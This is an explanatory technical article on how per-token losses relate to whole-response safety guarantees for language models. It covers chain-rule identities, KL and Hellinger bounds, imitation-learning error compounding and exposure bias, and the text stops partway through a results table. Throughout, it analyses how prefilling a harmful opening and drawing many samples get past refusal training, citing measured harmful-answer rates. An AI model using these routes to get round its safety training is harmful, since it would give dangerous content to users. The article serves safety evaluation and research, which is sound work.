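# Per-Token Training Losses and the Safety of Whole Responses

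## What does a per-token loss control?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers train these models largely with per-token losses, which are objectives with one term for each token of a training text. The higher the probability the model gave to that token, the smaller the term. Developers use these losses for pretraining on web text and for much of the later training. This includes much of the training that turns a base model (the model before safety training) into one that refuses dangerous requests, and several methods for making a model forget a text or avoid a phrase.

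People want safety training to control whole responses. They want the model not to give working instructions for a poison or reproduce somebody's medical record, but no single token is a recipe or a record. Training on a per-token loss sometimes gives exact, provable control over whole responses. When it doesn't, the problem comes from which partial texts and wordings the loss covered and how many responses somebody draws, rather than from summing the loss over tokens.

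### From probabilities to text

English tokens mostly correspond to words. In other languages they tend to be smaller. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The prompt is the text a user sends. The prefix is the prompt plus what the model has written of its response so far, and the next-token probabilities depend on the entire prefix.

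In the textbook's running example, the prefix is "So long and thanks for", and a toy model with four candidate tokens gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A rule then picks one token, which is added to the prefix. The model computes a new distribution from the longer prefix, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so the same prompt always yields the same response. Jurafsky and Martin explain that practitioners avoid it with large models because the text comes out generic and repetitive. Researchers still use it in safety evaluations, where a single reproducible answer per question is convenient. The usual alternative is sampling, which draws tokens at random from the distribution, so "your" comes up about 15 times in 100. Pure sampling can pick odd tokens, because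 a real vocabulary has so many of them that their small probabilities add up to a noticeable total. A University of Washington lecture illustrates the result with "The city of Paris is accordion Tuesday gravel."

Two adjustments to sampling can make unlikely tokens rarer. Temperature sampling divides the network's raw scores by a number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four tokens are nearly equally likely. Top-p sampling (or nucleus sampling) keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities total at least p, drops the others and rescales. With p at 0.9 the toy model keeps "all", "the" and "your", which total 0.92, and can no longer produce "that". The difference matters for claims about safety because temperature can only make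 an unlikely token rarer or more common, while top-p can reduce its probability to zero.

### Adding up losses, and adding up divergences

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the response before token $t$. The probability of the whole response is the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

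This factorisation is the chain rule of probability, and Chen (2026), in *How Generative Models Generate*, notes that it holds for any joint distribution. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, use it to build what they call the chain-rule defense. For every distribution over texts, however much planning went into writing them, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly. The one-token-at-a-time format therefore doesn't rule out a perfectly safe model. The defense shows only that such a predictor exists, and Bachmann and Nagarajan state that training may fail to find it.

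The standard per-token loss is cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A token with probability 0.99 costs 0.01 and a token with probability 0.5 costs 0.69. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms,

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = -\log P(y \mid x).$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has token losses of 0.693, 0.223 and 0.105, which add to 1.02. The probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities, 0.36, and its negative logarithm is also 1.02. Minimising the summed token losses therefore maximises the probability of the whole response.

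Software usually reports the average loss per token. Over a refusal of 50 tokens, an average of 0.1 gives a total loss of 5, so the model writes that exact refusal with probability $e^{-5}$, under 1%, even though an average of 0.1 looks excellent. Most of the remaining probability may well be on other refusals, but the low loss does not establish that.

During this training, called teacher forcing, the network predicts each token from the true preceding text, never from its own earlier guesses. Schmidt (2019) argues in *Generalization in Generation* that this practice follows from combining the factorisation with maximum likelihood, because if only the probability of the training text mattered, there would be no reason to use any other prefixes. The loss then has terms only at prefixes that occur in the training texts, but in use the model continues prefixes that it wrote itself. Researchers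 call this mismatch exposure bias, and how much harm it does in practice has to be measured.

Safety methods often compare two models instead of a model and a text. The standard measure is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the average of $\log P(y \mid x) - \log Q(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ drawn from $P$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value.

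This divergence splits up by token too. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, write out the proof. By the factorisation, the difference in log-probabilities is a sum of differences, one for each token. The difference at position $t$ depends only on the prefix and on the token at $t$, so later tokens drop out of its average. Hold the prefix fixed, average over the token, and what remains is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. Hence

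$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\; D\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}$ means an average over prefixes drawn from $P$, the first distribution in the divergence. If $P is the data distribution, the prefixes come from the training data. This is the case for cross-entropy training, whose loss differs from the divergence between data and model only by a constant. If $P$ is the model, the prefixes must be sampled from the model itself, which is called on-policy sampling. Averaging the token divergences over prefixes from any other source does not, in general, give the divergence between the two distributions over responses. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that the identity also holds from any fixed starting text, provided the prefixes after that point are sampled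 from $P$'s continuations of that text.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, examine how open-source code penalises a model for drifting from a reference model. One common implementation draws prefixes from the model being trained but in effect puts the reference model first in each token's KL term. They show that the resulting update is not the gradient, or even a partial gradient, of any whole-response divergence.

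Pinsker's inequality guarantees that if the whole-response divergence between $P$ and $Q$ is $D$, the probabilities they give to any set of responses differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. If $Q$ is a reference model known to be safe, a small divergence therefore limits the probability of harmful responses from $P$, and nobody has to list their possible wordings. The bound is coarse for rare events. Using it to certify that two models' rates of harmful responses differ by no more than one in 10,000 requires a divergence of about 0.00000002.

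### What a guarantee has to state

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies the probability that a response drawn from a model is labeled harmful, given a fixed prompt and maximum length. An oracle, which might be a trained classifier or a human moderator, labels each response harmful or harmless.

They picture the calculation as a tree. Each branch is a token with its probability, each leaf is a complete response, and the answer is the total probability of the harmful leaves. There are too many leaves to add up directly, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, responses of 100 tokens already give about $10^{470}$. Nobody can list all the harmful responses either, so the definition relies on an oracle to label them. It also counts every continuation of a harmful text as harmful. A response that starts on a recipe and then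 breaks off with an apology still counts against the model if the oracle had already labeled the opening harmful. This is reasonable if the opening does the damage, but harsh otherwise.

A sequence-level guarantee is an upper bound on this kind of probability, and it means little until four conditions are on the table: the prompts, the prefixes, the decoding rule and the number of samples. In symbols, for every prompt $x$ in a stated set and every permitted opening $s$ of the response,

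$$\Pr(\text{at least one of } k \text{ responses is harmful} \mid x, s, \text{decoding rule}) \le \delta.$$

A bound on the average risk over a set of prompts is easier to get than a bound for every prompt, but it is much weaker, because a few prompts can carry nearly all the risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary rewrites of a question, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

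Permitted openings matter because some interfaces let the caller write the first few tokens of the response, which the model must then continue. This is known as prefilling. Changing only the decoding rule can also change the answer. With the same prompt and model, Nazeri and colleagues saw no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. The number of samples matters because a user who dislikes an answer can generate another.

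A per-token loss can fall short of such a guarantee in three ways:

- **Other prefixes.** The loss had terms at some prefixes, and the response goes through different ones.
- **Many wordings.** The unwanted behavior covers a huge set of texts, and the loss had terms for only a few of them.
- **Accumulation.** The probability of harm in one response really is small, but there are many responses.

These problems need different fixes, but people often present evidence of one as evidence of another. A very small model is enough to distinguish them.

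### The two-step example

Suppose a response to a dangerous request has two steps. The first token is "refuse" with probability 0.99 or "comply" with probability 0.01. Harm follows "comply" with probability 0.9 and never follows "refuse".

A single sampled response is harmful with probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. If someone draws 100 independent samples, the chance that all are harmless is $0.991^{100}$, or about 0.40, so the chance that at least one is harmful is about 0.60. If someone forces the response to begin with "comply", the probability of harm rises to 0.9.

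Now a developer trains the model on refusals until "comply" has a probability of only 0.001.

| Probability of harm | "comply" at 0.01 | "comply" at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| At least one of 100 samples | about 0.60 | about 0.09 |
| One sample, forced to start with "comply" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding, forced to start with "comply" | 1 | 1 |

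Training reduced the loss on the refusal token from 0.010 to 0.001, and the risk in a single ordinary response fell tenfold with it. The forced figure did not change because no refusal in the training data contains the prefix "comply", so the loss has no term for what follows it. In this toy model, the two prefixes have separate probabilities by construction. A real network shares its parameters across all prefixes, so training on refusals could well shift what happens after "comply", but the loss doesn't determine in which direction.

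Greedy decoding gives both the best and the worst figures in the table, for the same model. An evaluator who runs one greedy response per prompt would record no harm in either column. Changing the temperature also changes the figures, but gradually. Before the extra training, the probability that one sample is harmful is about 0.0001 at temperature 0.5, 0.009 at temperature 1 and 0.07 at temperature 2.

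KL divergence can hide the same gap. Suppose a better model also complies 1% of the time, but then does harm with probability 0.1 instead of the original model's 0.9. The divergence between the two models at the prefix "comply" is 1.76. The chain rule weights that figure by how often the prefix occurs, so the divergence between whole responses is 0.01 × 1.76, or about 0.018. This small value accurately reflects unforced behavior, where the probability of harm is 0.009 for the original model and 0.001 for the better one. It is almost irrelevant when a user can prefill "comply", which raises those probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1.

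Training on the model's own samples puts some weight on the bad prefix, but only in proportion to how often the model reaches it. The usual implementation also leaves out part of the correction. Suppose a developer trains the original model toward the better one. Their first-token distributions already match, so the first token's own term contributes no gradient. But each "comply" leads to a prefix where the loss is 1.76, so the full gradient of the whole-response divergence would also make "comply" rarer. Tang and Munos, as well as Zucchet and Linderman, point out that common token-level code treats the sampled prefix as given and so omits this part of the gradient. Implementations leave it out because it is noisy and takes a lot of computation to estimate.

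The problem of many wordings arises when many different texts count as "harm". Suppose the 0.9 probability of harm after "comply" is split evenly among 900 harmful texts, each with probability 0.001, and the developer penalises nine of them until their probability is zero. At best, the probability of harm after "comply" falls from 0.9 to 0.891. At worst, the lost probability moves to the other 891 harmful texts and the total stays at 0.9.

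Raising the probability of one text constrains a model more than lowering the probability of one. Probabilities sum to one, so a model that gives a single refusal 0.99 has at most 0.01 left for everything else, in any wording. Giving a single harmful text 0.000001 leaves the probabilities of other harmful texts almost unconstrained. In practice, refusals also have many wordings, and no single one comes near 0.99 in a model that talks naturally. Still, this difference is a reason to expect more from training on good responses than from penalizing a list of bad ones.

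Risk accumulates over repeated samples even if the training has no flaw. For $k$ independent samples, each harmful with probability $p$, the chance of at least one harmful response is $1-(1-p)^k$. This is close to $kp$ while $kp$ is small, so cutting $p$ tenfold allows roughly ten times as many samples at the same risk. In the two-step example, drawing 1,000 samples from the improved model brings the risk back to about 0.59.

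A harmful output that is very unlikely on any one query can become likely across all the queries a public service receives. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They treat the probability of at least one harmful output a day as equal to the expected number, which is one, but that approximation fails when the expected number is this large. The actual probability is about 63%. Small tests would probably miss behavior this rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad behavior and extrapolates from the largest of those probabilities. Its forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had tested.

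Angell and colleagues also measured accumulation directly. They gave five small, open, safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. Phi-4 rose from 1.0% to 27.1% and Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request, and less safe after that.

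The comparison changes both the decoding rule and the number of samples, so accumulation does not explain all of the jump. An automatic judge labeled the responses, and its mistakes accumulate too. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would by itself put about 63% of the requests on the list. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's refusals, and the differences between models are too large for its errors to explain. Many of these requests had a low but nonzero probability of a harmful answer, which a single greedy response could not have revealed.

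## How fast can small errors grow over a long output?

Small error probabilities can add up within one response as well as across many. A model that picks a wrong token once in a thousand is more likely than not to pick at least one in a 1,000-token answer. That token becomes part of the prefix for every later token, so the damage depends on how the model continues from there.

The theory of this problem comes from imitation learning, the study of how a learner can copy an expert from recordings of the expert at work. Much of the theory developed around driving and robotics. At each step, the learner observes a state, such as a camera image of the road, and picks an action. For text, the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever or whatever wrote the training texts. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the learner to match the expert's actions in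 the states the expert visited. Teacher forcing is behavior cloning applied to text.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that when a learner is trained to imitate an expert, its errors can compound with the square of the task's length. Their bound applies to a task of $H$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the states that the expert visits, then the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $H^2\varepsilon$. If each error affected only the step where it occurred, the bound would be $H\varepsilon$.

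Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal derivation of the extra factor. The first error falls on step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the learner is completely lost from then on, it pays for all $H-t+1$ remaining steps. The expected cost is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\le\; \min(H,\ \varepsilon H^2).$$

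A learner that has an error rate of 0.001 per step and never recovers from an error averages about 368 bad steps in a 1,000-step response. About 37% of its responses contain no error, and the rest average about 580 bad steps each. At the same error rate, a learner that recovers at once from every error averages one bad step, and one that takes about ten steps to recover averages about ten.

The quadratic growth is clearer at a lower error rate. At 0.0001, the learner that never recovers has about 48 bad steps in 1,000 and about 187 in 2,000, so doubling the length nearly quadruples their number.

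Some tasks do behave this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen. The example's formula for the expected number of mistakes matches a sequence in which one slip inverts all later outputs until another slip inverts them back. With the same error rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the formula gives about 284 mistakes.

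However, the bound takes the error rate as given and doesn't predict what rate a trained learner will have. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on Ross and Bagnell's hard example, cloning makes no errors after a single demonstration. They then construct harder tasks where, for a fixed number of demonstrations, any method's performance falls short of the expert's by an amount that grows with $H^2$, even if the learner can query the expert during training. Their learner treats every state as a separate entry in a table, so it has no information about states it has never visited. A language model generalizes from one prefix to others, so this lower bound doesn't settle how fast errors grow in text.

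### Recoverability and DAgger

Ross and colleagues describe a task's tolerance for errors with a constant $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road, an expert driver corrects a small swerve within a few steps, so $u$ is small. Beside a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $H$.

If the learner disagrees with the expert at rate $\varepsilon$ in the states the learner reaches, its excess cost is at most $uH\varepsilon$. With $u = 10$ and the numbers above, the bound is ten steps. The bound requires both a recoverable task and a low error rate in the learner's own states. For example, a learner that has only seen an expert drive down the middle of the road hasn't been shown how to steer back onto it, even if the expert could do so.

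A wrong token stays in the text, so recovery means continuing well after it. A person who took over a calculation just after a slip could write "that should be 42" and carry on, with little effect on the score if it depends on the final answer. Under the scoring rule that Nazeri and colleagues use, however, a response that has already given a recipe cannot recover, even if it then apologizes.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues propose for lowering the error rate in the learner's own states. It works in rounds:

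1. Train a first learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so that the learner doesn't waste time in states that a better learner would never enter.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each recorded state.
4. Add these answers to all the data collected so far, train a new learner on everything, and repeat.

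At the end, the developer keeps the learner that does best on validation. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$, at least one learner has an excess cost of at most $uH\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the single best learner in hindsight, measured on the states from all the rounds. This error can be large when no available model can imitate the expert both on the road and in the ditch, and more data from the ditch will not fix that.

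For a language model, the third step means asking how a good writer would continue the model's own unfinished, possibly mistaken draft. This is expensive with human experts. On-policy distillation, covered in a later section, uses a stronger model as the expert instead.

### Log loss without the length penalty

Researchers long took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger over cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning with the log loss, the ordinary cross-entropy used to train language models, can avoid any explicit dependence on length.

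The result has three main assumptions. The class of models that training can choose from must contain the expert exactly (realizability). The total reward of a response must lie between 0 and a fixed $R$, so that the maximum possible loss of reward does not automatically grow with length. And the model must share its parameters across positions, as transformers do, because otherwise the number of candidate models grows with length and the result depends on $H$ again.

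Let $P^*$ be the expert's distribution over whole trajectories, each made up of a prompt and a response, and let $\hat P$ be the learner's. The paper measures the gap between them by the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D^2 = \sum_y \Big(\sqrt{\hat P(y)} - \sqrt{P^*(y)}\Big)^2,$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap. Training minimises the summed token losses on $n$ independent expert trajectories, choosing from a finite class $\Pi$ of models. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data,

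$$D^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

This bound has no length term. The summed token losses measure the likelihood of whole trajectories, so standard maximum likelihood theory applies with each trajectory as a single data point.

The step from this distance to performance is easiest to follow when the expert is deterministic. If the learner and the expert start from the same prompt, they produce the same text until they first disagree, so switching from the expert's prefixes to the learner's adds no error before that point. The probability that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same along the learner's text as along the expert's. After the first disagreement, the proof assumes that the learner loses the entire reward $R$.

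The learner with 368 bad steps is consistent with these results. It errs on average once in 1,000 steps, so it has a 63% chance of erring somewhere in the response. Under the three assumptions, log-loss training makes the chance of any disagreement fall in proportion to $1/n$, whatever the length. This requires the error rate per step to fall as responses get longer, which is possible because longer demonstrations contain more tokens to learn from. If every step carries its own reward, $R$ equals $H$ and the shortfall grows linearly with length instead of quadratically.

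People's writing is not deterministic, though. When the expert's choices involve randomness, the guaranteed bound on the shortfall in reward generally shrinks only with $1/\sqrt{n}$. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method, including DAgger, can improve on their bounds for every class of models. DAgger can still do better than cloning on particular tasks. In one two-step construction, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, while the right second action is easy to learn. Cloning needs a huge number of demonstrations to learn the first action, but DAgger can get it wrong and learn to correct it at the second step. Training for recovery after a harmful opening, which a later section discusses, relies on a similar possibility.

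Experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game fit the theory: regret, the shortfall against the expert, stayed about level or fell as the length grew from 50 to 500 steps. In the only text task, Foster and colleagues trained a small transformer to close sequences of brackets in the right order. There, with the number of demonstrations fixed, regret increased with length. They attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complicated expert, and therefore a larger class of models. The expert network's weights did grow with length, which supports this explanation, although weight size is only a rough proxy for complexity. Ordinary language probably has the same property, since an argument of 5,000 words is harder to write than one of 50. The next section covers measurements of whether language models drift in long outputs.

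### Harm that the expert never produces

The distance bound also limits the probability of harm directly. Let $E$ be a set of trajectories that the expert never produces, such as every response that contains a working recipe for a poison. For these trajectories $P^*(y)=0$. All terms in the sum for $D^2$ are at least zero, so keeping only the terms in $E$ gives

$$D^2 \ge \sum_{y\in E}\Big(\sqrt{\hat P(y)} - 0\Big)^2 = \hat P(E).$$

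The learner's probability of producing anything in $E$ is at most $D^2$, and hence at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. The constant multiplying $D^2$ depends on how the distance is defined. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a factor of one half in front of the sum, so under that definition the limit is $2D^2$.

With a million candidate models, 99% confidence and 100,000 demonstrations, the limit is about 0.00037, and it covers every wording of the harm. The two-step example suggested that training on good responses has this advantage, and there is now a proof.

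The theorem requires far more demonstrations for real networks. A network with only a million 16-bit parameters has up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and if all of them are counted, the theorem would require about 22 billion demonstrations for a limit of 0.001. Finer measures of complexity reduce that number, but the theorem is still more useful for explaining what matters than for certifying a particular chatbot.

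Training data is rarely free of harm. If the expert produces $E$ with probability $q$, the triangle inequality gives $\hat P(E) \le (\sqrt{q} + D)^2$. If $q = 0.001$ and $D^2$ is at most 0.00037, the learner's probability of harm is at most about 0.0026.

This guarantee is quite narrow when judged by the four conditions from the first section. It covers only prompts drawn as in the training data, responses that the model writes from the beginning, ordinary sampling and one sample. Over 1,000 independent samples, the limit on the probability of at least one failure rises from 0.00037 to 0.31. The guarantee doesn't cover greedy decoding, because the greedy response may have a tiny probability under sampling. It also gives almost no protection on a harmful prompt that makes up one in 10,000 training prompts, since the learner could fail on that prompt every time and still stay within 0.00037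 overall.

The guarantee does not limit the harm rate after prefixes that the expert never reaches. Suppose the expert always refuses, while the model starts with "comply" one time in 1,000. In the sum for $D^2$, the trajectories that begin with "comply" contribute exactly their total probability, 0.001, whether "comply" leads to harm 90% of the time, 10% of the time or never. More generally, the harm rate after a prefix is at most $D^2$ divided by the probability that the model writes that prefix. With $D^2$ at 0.00037, this limit exceeds 1, and is therefore uninformative, for any prefix that the model writes less than about once in 2,700 responses.

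More demonstrations of the same kind do not help, because the loss still has no term for what follows "comply". A user who prefills "comply" makes the model continue from a point the loss does not cover, regardless of the response's length.

### Imperfect demonstrations and imperfect models

The length-free guarantee brings the learner close to the source of its data, including that source's mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues study how hard it is to learn an expert's clean behavior when each of its actions comes from a noise distribution with probability $\eta$. If the learner has only recorded trajectories, the number it needs can grow exponentially with the trajectory length $H$ once $\eta$ exceeds roughly $1/H$. Roughly, this is because completely clean trajectories become very rare. At 1% noise, only about one in 23,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps contains no noise.

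Asking the same noisy expert about states that the learner reaches cuts the requirement to a polynomial in $H$, at least if the developer knows the noise level and distribution. In experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, methods of this kind clearly beat cloning when the expert was very noisy, but were only competitive with it when the expert was clean. So the earlier finding that DAgger has no general advantage in handling long outputs holds when the expert is worth copying exactly, but it can fail when the expert makes mistakes.

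The other idealisation is that some available model fits the data perfectly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop it. They compare the trained model with the best model in the class:

$$D^2(\hat P, P^*) \le C \cdot \min_{P \in \Pi} D^2(P, P^*) + \text{statistical error}.$$

More data can remove the statistical error but not the approximation factor $C$. For the log loss, they show that $C can be of order $H$, the response length, even with well-behaved models. If the best model has a squared distance of 0.0001 and responses are 1,000 tokens long, training may return a model with a squared distance of order 0.1. If some models assign zero probability to outcomes that do occur, $C$ can be infinite.

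*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the cause with a small example. Every token is 0 or 1, and the model has one adjustable number, $\theta$, between 0 and 1, which it uses in every context. In the common context, the true tokens are fair coin flips, and raising $\theta$ very slightly increases the model's probability of producing a 1. In a rare context, which occurs with probability $1/H$, the true response is all 1s, and raising $\theta$ greatly increases that probability.

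The log loss is lowest at $\theta = 1$, even though $\theta = 0$ gets the common context exactly right and fails only in the rare one. The rare context appears in one of every $H$ responses but adds $H$ badly predicted tokens when it does, so its total weight in the loss does not shrink as responses get longer.

For responses of 10,000 tokens, $\theta = 1$ raises the probability of a 1 in the common context from 0.5 to 0.5025. The expected number of 1s rises from 5,000 to 5,025, an increase of half a standard deviation. The squared Hellinger distance is then about 0.06, compared with at most 0.0002 for $\theta = 0$. Setting $\theta = 1$ also doesn't fix the rare context, where each token is now a 1 with probability 0.73, so the model still practically never writes 10,000 1s in a row.

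The failure in this example occurs only when a model cannot fit its training data perfectly, whereas the three gaps described in the first section can occur even with a perfect fit. Unlimited data would not prevent this failure, and unfamiliar prefixes are not the cause, because no token depends on the ones before it.

Changing the per-token loss may not stop errors from growing with output length. Rohatgi and colleagues consider any method that chooses the predictor for each position in turn, using the true distribution up to that position and its own earlier choices. They construct a case in which every such method has an approximation factor of at least order $H$, the output length, even if it knows the true distributions perfectly. The result covers minimizing any sum of per-position losses when positions share no parameters.

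This construction matters little in practice, however. Transformers share parameters, unlike the models in the construction, and the best model there has a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$. At 100 tokens, even 100 times that distance is less than $10^{-28}$. The evidence against the log loss itself is stronger, because its factor of order $H$ also appears at ordinary error sizes and, in the example with $\theta$, with shared parameters.

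In principle, a learner can keep the factor constant, as Rohatgi and colleagues do with the $\rho$-estimator, a technique from statistics. It compares candidate models in pairs on whole responses and returns the one that does best against its strongest rival. Each comparison uses a bounded score, so a few responses to which a model assigns almost no probability cannot dominate the result as they do the log loss. However, the method must search over all rivals for every candidate, which is impractical for large classes of models.

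For a simplified class of models with fixed features and adjustable linear weights, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, efficient algorithms can't avoid some of this error growth. None can get a factor smaller than every fixed power of $H$ when the number of weights is also large. When there are only two possible tokens, learning blocks of $K$ tokens at a time reduces the factor to about $H/K$, but the computing time grows steeply with $K$.

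Jiang and colleagues have since narrowed the range for the two-token case. Their efficient algorithm achieves a factor of order $\sqrt{H}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 100 instead of 10,000 for responses of 10,000 tokens. The algorithm reweights entire responses to keep a few with extreme gradients from spoiling the model's fit to the rest. They also prove, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can do better in general if it must return a model from the same class. Neither proof extends to deep networks.

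Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) object in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that the growth with $H$ comes from the choice of distance. If whole responses are measured by KL divergence, which the log loss minimises, the approximation factor can be arbitrarily close to 1. Length then affects the statistical error instead, which more data can reduce.

The theorem is correct, but a factor close to 1 is reassuring only if the best model has a small divergence. In the example with $\theta$, every setting has a KL divergence of at least 0.31 from the truth. With a divergence that large, an event's probability could be off by 0.40 under Pinsker's inequality. Yet the model with $\theta = 0$ gets the probability of every event right to within one in 10,000. Choosing a model by log loss therefore gives the wrong one for bounding the chance of a harmful response, and measuring the outcome in KL divergence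 doesn't reveal the mistake.

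## Do models drift when they continue their own text?

The quadratic bound from imitation-learning theory describes a learner that never recovers from its first error. Whether a language model behaves this way depends on how it handles prefixes that no person wrote, which has to be measured. Older experiments, on small models, tested whether generated text gets steadily worse as it gets longer. Recent experiments measure how many mistakes a model makes after specific mistakes are inserted into its output.

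### The origin of exposure bias

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks, which preceded today's transformers, to write image captions. They worried that early mistakes would compound. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, randomly chooses at each training token whether the network continues from the true previous token or from one it generated. The share of generated tokens rises during training.

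The method raised the score on CIDEr, a measure that compares a caption with captions written by people, from 89.5 to 92.1. A control run that used tokens drawn uniformly at random instead of the network's own reached 90.9, so noise unrelated to the network's mistakes gave more than half of the improvement on this measure.

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named exposure bias and found a flaw in its remedy, scheduled sampling. Suppose the training text is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk". Scheduled sampling still uses the fifth word of the training text as the target, so it teaches the network to write "walk" again. DAgger would avoid this, but it needs an expert's answer, which nobody can compute for open text. Ranzato and colleagues therefore rewarded the network for whole outputs.

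Schmidt argued that the training objective isn't at fault, because a network with enough capacity can match the training distribution under teacher forcing. On this view, exposure bias is a failure to generalize to new prefixes, judged by some standard other than likelihood that people usually leave unstated. Many of the proposed remedies would then work as regularizers, which discourage a network from memorizing its training data. The result with random tokens fits this view well. The problem would also include prefilled openings, which can be unfamiliar to the model even though it didn't write them.

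### Real prefixes against generated ones

If a model writes worse because it is continuing its own text, giving it real text instead should make the continuation much better. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it a 20-token prompt followed by 20 to 60 more tokens, taken either from the real article or from the model's own output. The model then wrote another 20 tokens, which they scored for quality and diversity.

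Real prefixes improved these scores by about 1% at most, and the advantage didn't grow with the length of the prefix. Runs with 80 and 100 tokens gave similar results. Human raters saw a gap of about 1% in quality and 3% in how well the continuation fitted the text before it. Some of that 3% comes from the prefix, since it is harder to write a continuation that fits a worse text.

Badly damaged prefixes did make the model's continuations worse. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of a real prefix, the score on one overlap measure fell by 6% at 20 tokens and 10% at 60. But much of this drop disappeared if the model wrote for a while before scoring began. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it keeps errors from accumulating in ordinary text.

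The test provides limited evidence about safety, for two reasons. A model that ignored its prefix altogether would pass, as He and colleagues point out. The scores are also averages, so a 1% drop could mean that every continuation is slightly worse or that one in a hundred is worthless.

Xu et al. (2019) ran a rival test in *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling*, comparing a model's continuations of prefixes from its training texts with its continuations of prefixes from unseen texts. Continuations got worse as prefixes got longer, and more so for the unseen texts. He et al. objected that people wrote all the prefixes, so the test measures the ordinary gap between training and test performance. This objection has little force if Schmidt is right that exposure bias is itself an instance of that gap.

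### Accumulation that perplexity misses

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion from He and colleagues. They had the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters) continue 20,000 Wikipedia openings of 50 tokens to a length of up to 512 tokens. A GPT-2 model with extra training on Wikipedia stood in for the expert. At each prefix, they measured the KL divergence between the expert's next-token distribution and the model's, then compared the total along the model's own text with the total along real text of the same length.

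Without accumulation, the two totals would be equal. Instead, the excess grew roughly in proportion to length, so the total grew almost quadratically.

| Decoding rule | Excess error on the model's own text |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% |
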